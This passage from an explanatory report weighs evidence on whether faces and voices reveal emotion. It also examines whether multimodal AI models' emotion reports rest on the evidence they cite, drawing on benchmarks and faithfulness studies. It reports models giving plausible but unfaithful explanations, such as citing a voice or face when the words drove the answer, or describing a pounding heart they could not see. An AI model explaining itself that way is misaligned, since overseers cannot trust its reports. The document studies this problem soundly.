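| People blind from birth | Unsupported to weak | Unsupported |

The only strong results came from posed expressions, which are weak evidence about feelings. *Faking It Isn't Making It* explains that a posed face has no underlying emotion to compare it with. People who pose anger show what they think an angry face looks like, which they may have learned from cartoons.

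The reviewers found no studies of spontaneous expressions in remote societies. The nearest evidence came from Ekman, who asked Fore people to show how they would look in various stories, then showed videos of nine of them to American students. The students chose the intended emotion from six words 73% of the time for happiness and 68% for sadness, but only 27% for surprise and 18% for fear, which is about what guessing would produce.

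The ratings for adults in developed countries are based largely on a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols. The version in the review covered 76 studies and 4,487 people. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, and the averages for individual emotions ranged from 11% to 35%.

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) later separated full expressions from partial ones. The full expression, coded with the Facial Action Coding System, accompanied the emotion only 13% of the time on average. Including partial expressions and results from other coding systems raised the average to 23%. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

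They also measured whether people who reported a stronger emotion made a stronger expression. The average correlation was 0.30. Squaring it gives 0.09, so differences in reported emotion accounted for about 9% of the differences in expression.

Barrett said in an interview that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry, and that they often scowl when they aren't. Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* gives about 35% for people in urban cultures, but that figure includes faces with only some of the movements of a scowl.

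These figures describe how often angry people scowl. An overseer who reads that the man in the meeting was scowling needs to know how often scowling people are angry. Working that out also requires counting scowls in people who aren't angry, which most of the studies don't report.

Some field studies suggest that such false positives are common. A Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the lip corners, is supposed to show genuine happiness, but people can make one deliberately when they aren't happy. It also isn't a very reliable sign of happiness. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 made a Duchenne smile. Whether a winner was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy he said he was. All eight smiles in the smaller study happened during social interaction.

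### The defenders' reply

*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same meta-analysis. It points out that emotions and the predicted facial signals go together quite strongly by the field's standards. A typical finding in social psychology is smaller, by a factor of as much as 1.5, and the association beats 76% of the results in earlier meta-analyses on personality and social behaviour.

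They also objected to which studies Durán and Fernández-Dols had included. The main analyses left out studies that compared the same person at different times. These studies matter because they remove the differences between people whose faces move a lot and people whose faces barely move. The analyses also didn't count studies of amusement towards happiness. The defenders argue that including both kinds of study would make the association even larger.

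Measurement error probably also makes the correlation look weaker than it is. Trained coders don't always agree, and someone who rates their anger 4 today might rate the same feeling 3 tomorrow. To correct for such errors, statisticians divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, or how consistent each measure is. Barrett and colleagues put the reliability of expert face coders at close to 0.80. If self-reports had a reliability of 0.70, an illustrative figure, a correlation of 0.30 would become 0.30 / √(0.80 × 0.70), or about 0.40, after correction.

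The association between expression and feeling is real and, as its defenders say, fairly large by the standards of their field. Barrett and her co-authors also conclude that the expected faces occur more often than they would by chance. But most effects in social psychology describe averages over many people and aren't used to decide what one person feels. A correlation of 0.40, which would still leave 84% of the differences in expression unexplained, is too weak for an overseer who has to accept or reject a report about one person.

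Larger studies with more emotions may give the defenders better evidence. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* compared people's facial reactions to 2,185 evocative videos with what they said they felt. It found 21 dimensions of emotion in the self-reports, and the faces predicted at least 12 of them. This is direct evidence about felt emotion, and it doesn't depend on six stereotyped faces. But the study also found "massive individual differences in experience", and facial reactions can help predict a dimension across thousands of recordings while being a poor guide to the feeling in any one recording.

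The association may also differ between groups of people. Durán and Fernández-Dols found that results varied from sample to sample. *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults* reports that many studies found no difference between the facial expressions of older and younger adults, but some found weaker expressions in older people and others found stronger ones.

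### Acted and spontaneous voices

Research on voices mostly measures what listeners hear, so it provides less evidence about what the speaker felt. Much of it uses actors. *Good vibrations*, a review of how people express positive emotions vocally, notes that acted recordings give researchers more control and more accurate acoustic measurements, while spontaneous ones are more natural.

*The Mirror to Our Soul?* (Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger, 2017) compared spontaneous and acted speech using 1,877 voice clips from 23 datasets. Listeners generally rated the spontaneous clips as more genuinely emotional, even when the researchers controlled for differences in intensity. The clips also differed acoustically, so a table of prosody based on actors might not fit how people speak in an ordinary meeting.

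Listeners recognised specific emotions in intense spontaneous speech about as well as earlier studies had found for posed speech. Juslin and colleagues conclude that the more intense the expression, the more clearly listeners hear a particular emotion. This supports those who defend a link between expression and feeling, although the actors' faces in Schatz's photographs showed no such pattern. The finding is less useful for judging speech in meetings, where hostility is often quiet.

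Emotion in ordinary speech can be much harder to recognise. *Encoding Conditions Affect Recognition of Vocally Expressed Emotions Across Cultures* compared emotional speech from radio interviews with acted versions. Listeners recognised fear and joy at rates near chance in both. The actors performed several sentences, and the researchers did not ask for exaggerated emotion or select the clearest clips, as many earlier studies had done. The high scores in those studies may therefore depend a good deal on how researchers chose the recordings.

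In *Effect of Acting Experience on Emotion Expression and Recognition in Voice*, Jürgens, Grass and colleagues (2015) also started with radio recordings, and had professional and inexperienced actors re-enact 80 emotional clips. Radio interviews contain real emotional speech but rarely come with a record of how the speaker felt at each moment, so the recording alone can't confirm that a speaker who sounds angry felt angry.

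### What a scowl is worth

Bayes' rule turns the rate at which angry people scowl into the chance that a scowling person is angry:

P(anger | scowl) = P(scowl | anger) × P(anger) / P(scowl)

P(scowl) is the probability of a scowl, whether or not the person is angry. Suppose an overseer checks 1,000 moments from recorded meetings. People are angry in 10% of them and scowl in 30% of those angry moments. The probability that a scowling person is angry then depends on how often people scowl when they aren't angry.

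| | They scowl in 5% of other moments | They scowl in 15% of other moments |
|---|---|---|
| Scowls in the 100 angry moments | 30 | 30 |
| Scowls in the 900 other moments | 45 | 135 |
| Chance that a scowl means anger | 30 / 75 = 40% | 30 / 165 = 18% |

In both cases, most scowls occur without anger because moments without anger are nine times as common as moments with it. A scowl is still evidence of anger, since it raises the chance from 10% to 40% in one case and 18% in the other. The absence of a scowl is much weaker evidence, lowering the chance only to about 8% in both cases. An overseer therefore shouldn't reject "he is angry" merely because a helper finds no scowl in the crop.

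Only the 30% figure has a source, and it rounds up Barrett's "less than 30 percent". The other inputs are illustrative. People might be angry in far fewer than 10% of the moments in a typical meeting. The photographs of actors suggested a false-positive rate of about 8%, which would make the chance 29%, but actors posing for a book may scowl more or less often than people at work. The false-positive rate could easily exceed 15% in a meeting where people are squinting at a slide.

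A second clue can help. Suppose the man's voice also rises in a way that is three times as common in anger as at other times (another illustrative figure). If his voice and face were independent clues, the 40% would rise to 67% and the 18% to 40%. They probably aren't independent, because a man who strains to follow a discussion over the air conditioning may lower his brows and raise his voice for the same reason. The true gain would then be smaller.

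### What would settle the question

A decisive study would record people throughout ordinary days and ask them at random moments what they felt. Coders who didn't know the answers would list the movements of each face and describe each voice. The researchers would then publish how often each expression occurred with and without each emotion in several cultures, including small-scale societies.

An overseer could trust an expression on its own only if it did better than the review's cutoffs. Suppose people scowled in 90% of angry moments and 10% of others, at the top of the "strong" range for both reliability and specificity. If they were angry 10% of the time, only half of their scowls would occur with anger. If they scowled in 70% of angry moments and were still angry 10% of the time, they would have to scowl in fewer than 1% of other moments for nine in ten scowls to occur with anger. Finding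 this in several cultures would vindicate the view that expressions are readable signals. If scowls were about as common without anger as with it, the face alone would be useless as evidence of anger.

A result between these extremes seems much more likely, but it would not settle the theoretical dispute. Both camps expect expressions to vary, but they disagree about how much and why, according to the *Supplemental Material* to the 2019 review.

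The same recordings could help decide between the two theories. If people made the expected faces much more often when they were alone and had no reason to hide anything, that would support the basic emotion theorists. The judo winners smiled mainly at other people, which does not fit that prediction well.

Even this study would show only how well expressions match what people say they feel. *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* suggests testing whether an expression predicts what the person does next, and notes that there is little evidence on this so far. If people regularly interrupted a colleague or walked out after making a face that observers call angry, that face would be a useful warning even if nobody could confirm the anger. An overseer could check such predictions against the rest of the recording.

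## Whether a model's emotion report comes from the evidence it points to

Even if expressions tracked feelings closely, a report of anger would only be as good as the evidence the model used, which may not be the face or voice it points to. The model may have inferred the emotion from the words people spoke, the setting, or a guess about how people usually feel in such scenes, and then pointed to where a reader would expect the evidence to be.

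Suppose that between 02:14 and 02:19 the man in the meeting says, "That's the third deadline your team has missed, and I'm tired of excuses." The model reports that his tone turns hostile and cites that time span. A model with only the transcript could have written the same report and would have picked the same five seconds, because they contain the hostile words. The helper plays the span, hears a raised voice and agrees. The time span is correct and the man may well be hostile, but the model might not have used his voice.

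Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names the evidence that produced the model's answer. A model can report an emotion correctly and still give an unfaithful explanation, so if its answer is that a man is hostile, checking whether he is won't show which evidence it used. Researchers have to separate the possible sources by experiment, for instance by changing the voice while keeping the words the same.

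### Bland words in an angry voice

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, built a benchmark called LISTEN for this purpose. It has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about the emotion in short clips, which last 3.5 seconds on average, and it sorts them into four conditions:

- Neutral words (3,428 questions). Actors speak bland sentences in various emotional tones. Some of the clips come from RAVDESS, including "Kids are talking by the door".
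- Matching words (3,155). The words and the voice express the same emotion, as when someone says "What the hell is this?" in frustration.
- Conflicting words (381). These are mostly sarcastic lines from television, such as praise for a party in an irritated voice.
- No words (975). The clips contain only sounds such as laughs and sighs.

In the first three conditions, the researchers gave the models the transcript, the recording or both. They tested six models, one of which accepts only text.

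A raw score on such a test means little unless we know what a model could score by guessing. With eight options, picking at random gives 12.5%. Always picking the most common label gives that label's share of the clips, which can be higher. The researchers also calculated a third baseline, for a model that keeps its usual mix of answers but ignores the clips. If a model gives answer *i* with frequency *pᵢ*, and that answer is correct for a share *qᵢ* of the clips, its expected score is the sum of *pᵢqᵢ*. If 70% of clips are neutral and 30% angry, a model that answers "neutral" 90% of the time and "angry" 10% of the time, regardless of the clip, will score 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%. Only the part of a score above this baseline suggests that the model used the clips.

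The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest average score of the six.

| Condition | Input | Score (%) | Same mix of answers, ignoring the clips | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | Recording | 34.9 | 12.8 | 16.9 |
| Neutral words | Recording and transcript | 41.7 | 12.9 | 16.9 |
| Matching words | Transcript | 38.8 | 15.7 | 26.5 |
| Matching words | Recording | 37.6 | 16.9 | 26.5 |
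| Matching words | Recording and transcript | 40.2 | 14.3 | 26.5 |
| Conflicting words | Recording | 36.9 | 22.5 | 39.0 |
| Conflicting words | Recording and transcript | 42.6 | 23.3 | 39.0 |
| No words | Recording | 15.7 | 9.3 | 32.6 |

On the sentences with neutral wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored nearly three times what it would have scored just by favoring its usual answers. The words could not have helped, so it must have used the voice. The study's title therefore goes too far for this model in suggesting that these models "just transcribe." But Gemini used the voice poorly, calling 43% of the angry recordings neutral.

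Adding the transcript raised Gemini's score to 41.7% but lowered that of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a smaller open model, from 34.0% to 19.8%. Qwen called 48% of the angry recordings neutral without the transcript and 76% with it. The recordings were the same, so Qwen seems to have given more weight to the bland wording than to the angry voice. Part of either change may come from the questions, which the researchers phrased differently when they supplied both inputs.

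The matching condition is closest to a man who says hostile things in a hostile voice. In this condition, Gemini scored about the same with the transcript as with the recording, so adding the voice didn't measurably change its score. A correct answer here doesn't show whether the model used the words or the voice.

When the words and the voice conflicted, Gemini did worse from the recording than a program that always gave the most common label. With the transcript, it did 3.6 points better than that program, but with so few questions, that difference could easily be luck. The models labeled a large share of these clips "ridicule" or "frustration". They apparently detected the sarcasm but couldn't identify the emotion behind it.

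Models did worst on the wordless sounds. Gemini scored 15.7%, close to random guessing, and the best models scored 22.7%. Always giving the most common label would have scored 32.6%. Chen and colleagues conclude that models can barely interpret emotion without words, but one of their published examples suggests that flaws in the test also contributed. The example is a laugh labelled "excitement", and the model's answer of "happiness" was marked wrong. The question also asked about the "literal meaning of this statement", although a laugh has no literal meaning.

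The researchers give no human scores for any condition, and people would not score 100% either, because raters often disagree about emotion in speech. The size of the gap between models and people is therefore unknown.

### Newer audio models

LISTEN tested models from 2025. A later paper, *Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026), included Gemini 3.1 Pro and compared each original recording with synthetic voices reading the same words. A model that does equally well with both is getting its answers from the words. On 30 tasks about the recording as a whole, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.3% with the original recordings and 27.7 points less with the synthetic ones. Nineteen open models averaged 46.7% with the originals and lost 9.8 points. So Gemini 3.1 Pro gets a good deal from sound beyond the words, while most open models get much less. The tasks cover emotion but also the speaker's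 gender and accent, background noise and the number of speakers, so the 27.7-point drop doesn't measure emotion recognition alone.

Peng and colleagues also looked for the missing information inside two open models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts an answer from the numbers in one layer of the model. Using an early layer of Gemma-4 12B, a probe correctly identified the higher-pitched of two stretches of speech 97.9% of the time. The model itself was right 49.4% of the time, which is about chance. The comparison favours the probe, because the researchers trained it on the correct answers and supplied the start and end of each stretch. But when they trained small additional components in the model's middle layers, the model's score on recognising emotions in the IEMOCAP recordings rose from 11.8% to 38.9%. That suggests the model had been taking in information about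 the voice without using it in its answers.

Pain isn't an emotion in the usual sense, but it raises the same problem. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) tested whether seven audio models could tell if a speaker was in pain. It used recordings of 51 people from an experiment in which participants held a hand in water at 0 to 4 °C, with warm water as a control. The participants read bland sentences aloud and also stated how much pain they were in.

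When the speakers stated their pain, the models scored between 89.1% and 99.7%. On the bland sentences, where only the voice could reveal it, they all scored between 48.1% and 50.2%, about the 50% that guessing would give. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.7% when the pain was stated and 50.0% on the bland sentences. The voices did contain a modest signal, since an ordinary classifier using acoustic measurements reached 65.7% on speakers it hadn't heard before.

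Gemini could detect exaggerated differences in pitch and loudness but still had trouble recognizing pain in a voice. When clips were altered to exaggerate a difference, it correctly picked the higher-pitched one every time and the louder one 96% of the time. But when given recordings of the same speaker reading the same sentence with and without pain, it picked the painful version only 52.4% of the time. Adding written measurements of pitch, loudness and other features to the prompt raised this to 82.2%. With the measurements and no recording, it reached 89.4%.

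An accurate description of a voice doesn't prove that the model based its conclusion on the voice. A model might correctly report that the man gets louder at 02:14, and a helper could confirm it with a sound meter, but the model could still have inferred "hostile" from his complaint about excuses.

Li and colleagues also reran LISTEN's neutral sentences on four models, giving each model a second clip for comparison. None of the four was a Gemini model, so the rerun doesn't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro would improve on its predecessor's 34.9%.

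Another way to separate the sources is to make emotional words contradict the voice. One test in *DEAF* (2026) does this with 104 English sentences in angry, happy, neutral and sad tones. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Billa in which models followed the text far more often than a conflicting voice, even when told to trust the voice. The same work measured the mismatch between words and voice in three existing sets of recordings, without staging any conflict, and found that it predicted the models' errors.

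However, one study found evidence that models rely partly on the recording itself. Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller (2026), in *Acoustic Cue Alignment in Audio Language Models for Speech Emotion Recognition*, added short written cues about a clip's energy, pitch and other qualities to the prompt, then changed the cues without changing the recording. The models' answers didn't collapse even when the changes were large. But a recording contains words as well as tone, so this doesn't show that the models were using the tone.

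### Teeth and eyebrows

*Reading Smiles* (Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined what models use to judge the emotion in a face. The researchers took 3,500 photographs from AffectNet, a large collection of faces from the internet, with 500 for each of seven labels (six emotions and neutral). One person marked whether the teeth were visible in each photograph. The researchers then tested ten general-purpose models. They call the best one GPT-4o, but their full results table lists it as the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

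Each model's score is its average recall, which is the share of each emotion's photographs that it labels correctly, averaged over the seven labels. GPT-4o scored .56 when the teeth were visible and .45 when they weren't. A specialised program for recognising expressions also scored lower without visible teeth, at .39 compared with .46.

The models may use teeth as a shortcut, but this comparison can't establish that because the two groups contain different photographs. Averaging over the emotions keeps the many toothy happy faces from dominating the score, but a frightened face with an open mouth probably also shows stronger fear than one with a closed mouth. People might do worse on the closed mouths too. To isolate the effect of teeth, researchers would need to edit them out of a photograph and see whether the model's answer changed.

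The researchers also had GPT-4o list facial details along with the emotion, such as whether the brows were raised, and score valence and arousal. They then used linear regression to predict its valence scores from its own list. In simplified form, the result was:

valence = constant + 0.64 × (brows raised) + 0.39 × (brows relaxed) + 0.08 × (teeth visible) − 0.39 × (forehead wrinkled) + …

Each bracket is 1 if the model reported that detail and 0 if it didn't. The full equation accounted for 72% of the variation in the model's valence scores, and a similar one accounted for 77% of the variation in arousal.

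These figures show that the model's statements are consistent with one another, but not that the details caused the scores, because both sides of the equation come from the model. The model may have detected raised brows and given a pleasant score because of them, or it may have classified the face as happy first and then generated details and a score to match. Either process would produce the same equation.

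The instructions make the second possibility hard to dismiss. They included a sample answer that gave the emotion first, then the facial details, then the scores. A language model writes its answer in order, so if it followed the sample, it named the emotion before it listed any details. The sample also paired visible teeth and raised brows, which are an odd sign of pleasure, with happiness and a valence of 0.85, so the model may have copied some of the pattern from there.

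GPT-4o's statements about teeth were right only 69% of the time. When it reported teeth that weren't visible, it usually called the face happy, even when the label was surprise or anger. Tsangko and colleagues think the model infers a smile from the teeth, then happiness from the smile. But it would make the same mistakes if it first decided the face was happy and then added the teeth.

### Covering the face

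If a model gets its answer from a face, covering the face should make the answer worse. Saim, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Anatomy of a Feeling*, tested this with photographs of people in everyday settings, from EMOTIC and a similar collection, HECO. They used a plain prompt that asked only for the emotion, and a detailed one that explained how bodies express emotion and asked the model to describe the relevant body parts. The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

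| Photographs | Prompt | Face visible | Face covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HECO | Plain | 30.6 | 16.9 |
| HECO | Body-focused | 34.5 | 31.5 |
| EMOTIC | Plain | 28.6 | 15.6 |
| EMOTIC | Body-focused | 27.7 | 26.0 |

With the plain prompt, covering the face cut the scores nearly in half. This is fairly good evidence that the model normally relies on faces, so a box around a face will often mark something it used. With the body-focused prompt, however, the model did almost as well without the face, so it must have been able to get most of its answers from the body or the surroundings. If such a model boxes a visible face and names the right emotion, the face may still have contributed little.

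When faces in HECO were covered, the head and face fell from 41% to 5% of the body parts the models mentioned, and limbs rose from 17% to 50%. But the researchers had told the models not to focus on the covered area, so the change may only show that the models followed instructions. When faces were visible, the heart was among the three body parts mentioned most, though it can't be seen in a photograph. The prompt had asked for inner sensations as well as visible signs. One model correctly labelled a snowboarder happy but described a pounding heart and a rush through the veins, neither of which it could have seen.

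The researchers also made attention maps for Llama-3.2-11B, which show how much weight the model gives to each part of an image. With faces visible, the weight was mostly on the face, especially the mouth. With faces covered, it either stayed around the covered area or moved away without increasing on the body. This suggests that a model can keep giving weight to the area around a face after the face is covered. The maps don't show whether the body-focused prompt would have redirected the model, because they were made with a bare question about the emotion.

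### What the report adds to the transcript

An overseer who already has the transcript can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose people are hostile in 10% of the moments in a meeting, and words like the man's are four times as common in hostile moments as in others. The transcript alone raises the chance that he is hostile to 31%. If a hostile tone is a separate clue, three times as common in hostile moments, hearing it would raise the chance to 57%. But if the model took "hostile tone" from the words, its report adds nothing and the chance stays at 31%. (All these rates are illustrative.)

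The transcript can also help the overseer guess where the report came from. If the man had only said "Let's go back to slide four", a model relying on the words would have no reason to call him hostile. On LISTEN's neutrally worded sentences, Gemini 2.5 Pro, given both the recording and the transcript, called 54% of the angry recordings angry and almost none of the neutral ones. So a report of hostility is better evidence about the voice when the words are bland than when they are insulting.

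This rule isn't reliable for every model. In the pain experiment, OpenAI's gpt-realtime reported pain in 85% of the recordings that had none, even though the sentences were bland. When given only the transcripts, it reported pain 6.3% of the time. Something about receiving audio made it report pain, whether or not the voice expressed it.

The absence of a report means much less. Even with both inputs, Gemini called 29% of the angry recordings neutral, so the overseer shouldn't assume everyone was calm just because the summary doesn't mention anyone's tone.

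The same doubt applies to the box around the woman's face. In the GPT-4o regression, raised brows went with a more pleasant score than relaxed brows when other details were equal. A model that scores brows this way would be unlikely to infer "anxious" from her brows alone. It might have inferred anxiety from the announcement that her project will close, then boxed her face because people look for anxiety there.

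### When the words are better evidence

People use words and settings too. When raters judged the photographs of actors, the written scene usually influenced them more than the face did. Someone who hears the man complain about excuses takes in his words and voice together, and probably couldn't say how much each contributed. If Barrett is right that expressions mean little without context, a model that judged the man by tone alone would be making a mistake.

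The raters who labeled training and test collections such as the podcast corpus and EMOTIC also had the words or the setting, so a model that ignored that information would probably match their labels less often.

This is a good defence of the conclusion that the man is hostile, but not of the claim about his tone. A model that relied on his words should cite them, for example "he sounds irritated and complains about excuses". The overseer could then check the complaint in the transcript and treat only the irritation as new information. Some researchers train models to give explanations like this.

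Using context is sensible only if the model can set it aside when the voice contradicts it. A colleague who says "great job" in a flat voice after a failed presentation probably isn't pleased, and most people would notice. LISTEN's sarcastic clips and Billa's experiment suggest that models often fail in such cases. Someone with a transcript most needs a report on tone in these cases, because the words alone would mislead them.

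## Whether an emotion report can be broken into checkable claims

An overseer can check a report more easily if it separates what a speaker said from how they sounded. Some researchers go further and split the whole report into short claims, then check each one against the recording.

Suppose a model expands "she looks anxious" into a paragraph about the woman in the meeting. Someone could split the paragraph like this.

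| Claim | Category | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| Her brows are raised | Expression | In the frame |
| She grips the edge of the table | Action | In the frame |
| She pauses before she answers | Audio | In the sound just before her answer |
| She comes across as uneasy | Instinct | In people's impressions of her |
| She has just heard that her project will close, so the pause and the raised brows point to worry | Logic | The announcement is in the recording, but the "so" isn't |
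| She is anxious | Conclusion | In her own state, or in what observers would say |

A helper with the recording would need about a minute to settle the claims about her brows, hands and pause. The other claims need a judgment about what those details mean.

The categories come from *Multi-Faceted Evaluation and Mitigation of Emotion Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2026). The researchers adapted the perceptual categories (expression, action and audio) from Ekman's work on emotional signals. They based instinct, logic and conclusion, which they call psychological categories, on research that separates sharing another person's feeling from working out what it is.

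### Counting the unsupported claims

Zeng and colleagues had 19 multimodal models describe the emotion in 532 clips. A language model split each description into claims and gave each claim a category. A judge model with access to the clip then marked every claim as supported or unsupported. The Emotion Hallucination Rate is a simple fraction:

rate = unsupported claims / all claims

The researchers calculated the rate for each category, for the perceptual and psychological groups, and for all claims together. The table gives the rates for four of the models as percentages. Qwen3-VL-30B doesn't accept sound, so it has no audio rate.

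| Category | Qwen3-VL-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | AffectGPT | Emotion-LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | 3.8 | 7.0 | 37.7 | 40.7 |
| Action | 12.1 | 15.8 | 55.6 | 77.9 |
| Audio | – | 27.6 | 53.0 | 40.0 |
| **All perceptual** | 6.1 | 15.4 | 48.7 | 51.6 |
| Instinct | 19.5 | 24.0 | 34.9 | 50.0 |
| Logic | 19.2 | 16.1 | 25.0 | 12.4 |
| Conclusion | 15.8 | 12.2 | 22.2 | 36.8 |
| **All psychological** | 18.3 | 20.1 | 27.3 | 33.4 |

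Qwen3-VL-30B seldom described a movement that the judge couldn't find, but the judge rejected nearly one in five of its inferences. For Emotion-LLaMA, a model trained specifically for emotion, more than half of the claims about faces, bodies and voices had no support, compared with a third of the inferences.

Ten of the 19 models made more perceptual than psychological errors. They include three emotion-trained models (Emotion-LLaMA, AffectGPT and R1-Omni) but also older general-purpose ones such as Otter and Video-ChatGPT, so training for emotion can't fully explain this. Perceptual error rates ranged from 5.7% to 51.6%, while no model had a psychological error rate below 16.9%. Better models seem to have improved much more at describing people than at interpreting them. Newer commercial models may do better at both tasks than the two tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

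Emotion-LLaMA had the highest rate of perceptual errors of all 19 models and the lowest rate of logic errors. These results are compatible because the judge assesses a logic claim partly against the reasoning the model has already given, so a model can describe a gesture that nobody made and still draw a logical conclusion from it.

A model could lower its rate under this formula by adding safe claims, such as "her eyes are open". The formula also doesn't penalize omissions, so a description of the woman that left out the news about her project would score no worse. Finally, the overall rate depends on the mix of perceptual and psychological claims. Emotion-LLaMA's overall rate was 35.6%, close to its psychological rate, which implies that only about 12% of its claims were perceptual. A reader who saw only the overall rate would not know how often those perceptual claims were made up.

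### Who decides what counts as supported

The judge needs the recording, so an overseer who has only the text can't run this check and has to trust the judge's verdicts. Zeng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3 as judges, and the five models with the lowest overall rates, including Qwen2.5-Omni, are all from the Qwen family. These may be good models, but a judge is also likely to overlook mistakes it would make itself. Qwen2.5-Omni is a doubtful judge of tone in particular, because its 7B version called most of LISTEN's angry recordings neutral when it also had their bland transcripts.

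The judge marks a claim about raised brows "supported" if it finds raised brows in the clip, but it marks "she is anxious" supported if it watches the clip and accepts the word. It has no record of what the person felt and isn't given human raters' answers, so its verdict on a conclusion is a second opinion, like that of the helper who opened the crop, except that the judge has the whole clip.

Three experts scored the models' output on 100 randomly chosen clips for comparison with the judge's scores. The correlation was 0.84 and the kappa was 0.77. These figures are high for work on emotion, but they combine all six categories. People and models probably agree more easily about whether a brow is raised than about whether someone is anxious, so the combined figures could hide weak agreement on conclusions. Even perfect agreement would show only that the judge perceives the clips as the experts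 do.

In *XEmoGPT*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) check a model's description without a judge that sees the input. They split the description into cues and compare each one with cues from a description that people wrote. A text model scores the similarity of every pair, and each cue keeps its best score. The average over the model's cues measures how much of its description also appears in the human one. Because the human description is the standard, the researchers acknowledge that a real detail counts as an error if the annotators left it out. Similar wording can also inflate the score, because "her brows are raised" and "her brows are lowered" share most of their words.

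### Faithful and plausible explanations

A claim that everyone accepts may not have influenced the model's answer. An explanation is plausible if it sounds right and fits the picture, but it can be plausible without being faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. For example, "Her brows are raised" is true and plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model inferred the woman's anxiety from the announcement about her project.

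Researchers sometimes use "faithful" for the weaker property. *TAG* (2026), which trains models to connect their reasoning about faces to action units, instructs a judge to score an explanation's "visual faithfulness" from 1 to 5, based on whether the features it mentions are visible in the image. An explanation that cited the woman's brows could get full marks even if the model had ignored them.

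To test faithfulness in the stricter sense, researchers have to change the evidence, as they did when they covered faces. In *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) do this inside a model called FACR. One part of FACR gives each action unit in a face a number between 0 and 1. Another part predicts pain or an emotion from those numbers alone. To remove a lowered brow, the researchers set its number to 0 and leave the others unchanged.

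They also needed to know which action units ought to matter. For most emotions that is exactly what scientists dispute, but researchers on pain have a standard formula, the Prkachin–Solomon pain intensity score:

pain score = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

AU4 is a lowered brow, AU6 raised cheeks, AU7 tightened eyelids, AU9 a wrinkled nose, AU10 a raised upper lip and AU43 closed eyes. Each "max" takes the stronger of two movements. If a face has a lowered brow at strength 3, raised cheeks at 2, tightened eyelids at 4, a raised upper lip at 1 and closed eyes (which count as 1), its score is 3 + 4 + 1 + 1, or 9.

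In the collection the researchers used, a video frame counts as showing pain if this score is above zero. The six action units determine that label, so they are the right ones for a model to use to predict it. But the score doesn't measure what someone feels, since a man who lowers his brows to read a slide would also score above zero.

During training, the researchers gave FACR a chart of which action units matter for each answer and penalised it for departing from the chart. Call the drop in the answer's score after a removal the "change". The penalties were:

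- For an action unit that the chart links to the answer: max(0, margin − direction × change). The direction is 1 if the movement supports the answer and −1 if it counts against it, so the penalty disappears once the removal moves the score far enough in the right direction.
- For any other action unit: change². The penalty is zero only if the removal makes no difference.

They trained a second copy without these penalties and tested both on 48,398 frames of 25 people, always on people the model hadn't seen in training.

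| Measure | Without the penalties | With the penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the action units the model invoked and the six in the formula (1 is complete) | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Removing one of the six moved the answer the right way | 43% | 59% |
| Removing any other action unit left the answer alone | 61% | 91% |
| Detection of pain (AUC) | 0.83 | 0.79 |

AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random frame with pain than to a random frame without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The copy without penalties detected pain slightly better even though it relied largely on the wrong action units, so this flaw could not be detected from its accuracy.

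The 59% is a slightly harsh measure of FACR. If someone's eyelids are at 4 and their cheeks at 2, the formula doesn't use the cheeks, so removing them wouldn't change the output of a model that followed the formula exactly. The test would count that as a failure.

### Following the wrong chart

The overlap of 0.57 measures agreement with the same six action units that the researchers trained FACR to use. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result as evidence that FACR continues to follow the chart on new faces. They don't claim that it discovered the chart.

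In their next experiment, they trained FACR to recognise six emotions and a neutral face, and gave one version a chart with scrambled links between action units and emotions. This version followed its chart too. Its agreement with the scrambled chart was 0.71, compared with 0.44 for the original. It also recognised emotions about as well as the others, with an average F1 of 0.24, compared with 0.22 for the version with the original chart. An overseer who knew only the model's accuracy and that it was faithful to its chart couldn't have told that the chart was scrambled.

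The original chart was also poor, because the researchers had derived it from action units that another AI model, GPT-4V, had labelled. Only 24% of the action units that FACR used were present in the faces. When the researchers replaced the chart with EMFACS, a standard table of the movements that are supposed to express each emotion, the figure rose to 59%.

The researchers call the EMFACS chart "verified", but they tested only whether the movements were on the face. Their test can't show that someone who makes those movements feels the emotion the chart lists for them.

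FACR's written explanations often failed to reflect its numbers. When a language model wrote them freely, removing an action unit from the numbers removed it from the text only 6% of the time. The language model apparently named action units that usually occur together, whatever the numbers were. The rate of removal rose to 62% when the researchers made it very hard for the language model to name an action unit whose number was low.

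FACR is a small system built for this test. A general-purpose multimodal model has no list of action units that an outsider can set to zero. The researchers also gave an ordinary language model a written list of action units, then deleted one and asked again. Its answer changed as the chart predicted 57% of the time. This tests the step from the list to the emotion, but not whether the list came from the face.

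### From the parts to the emotion word

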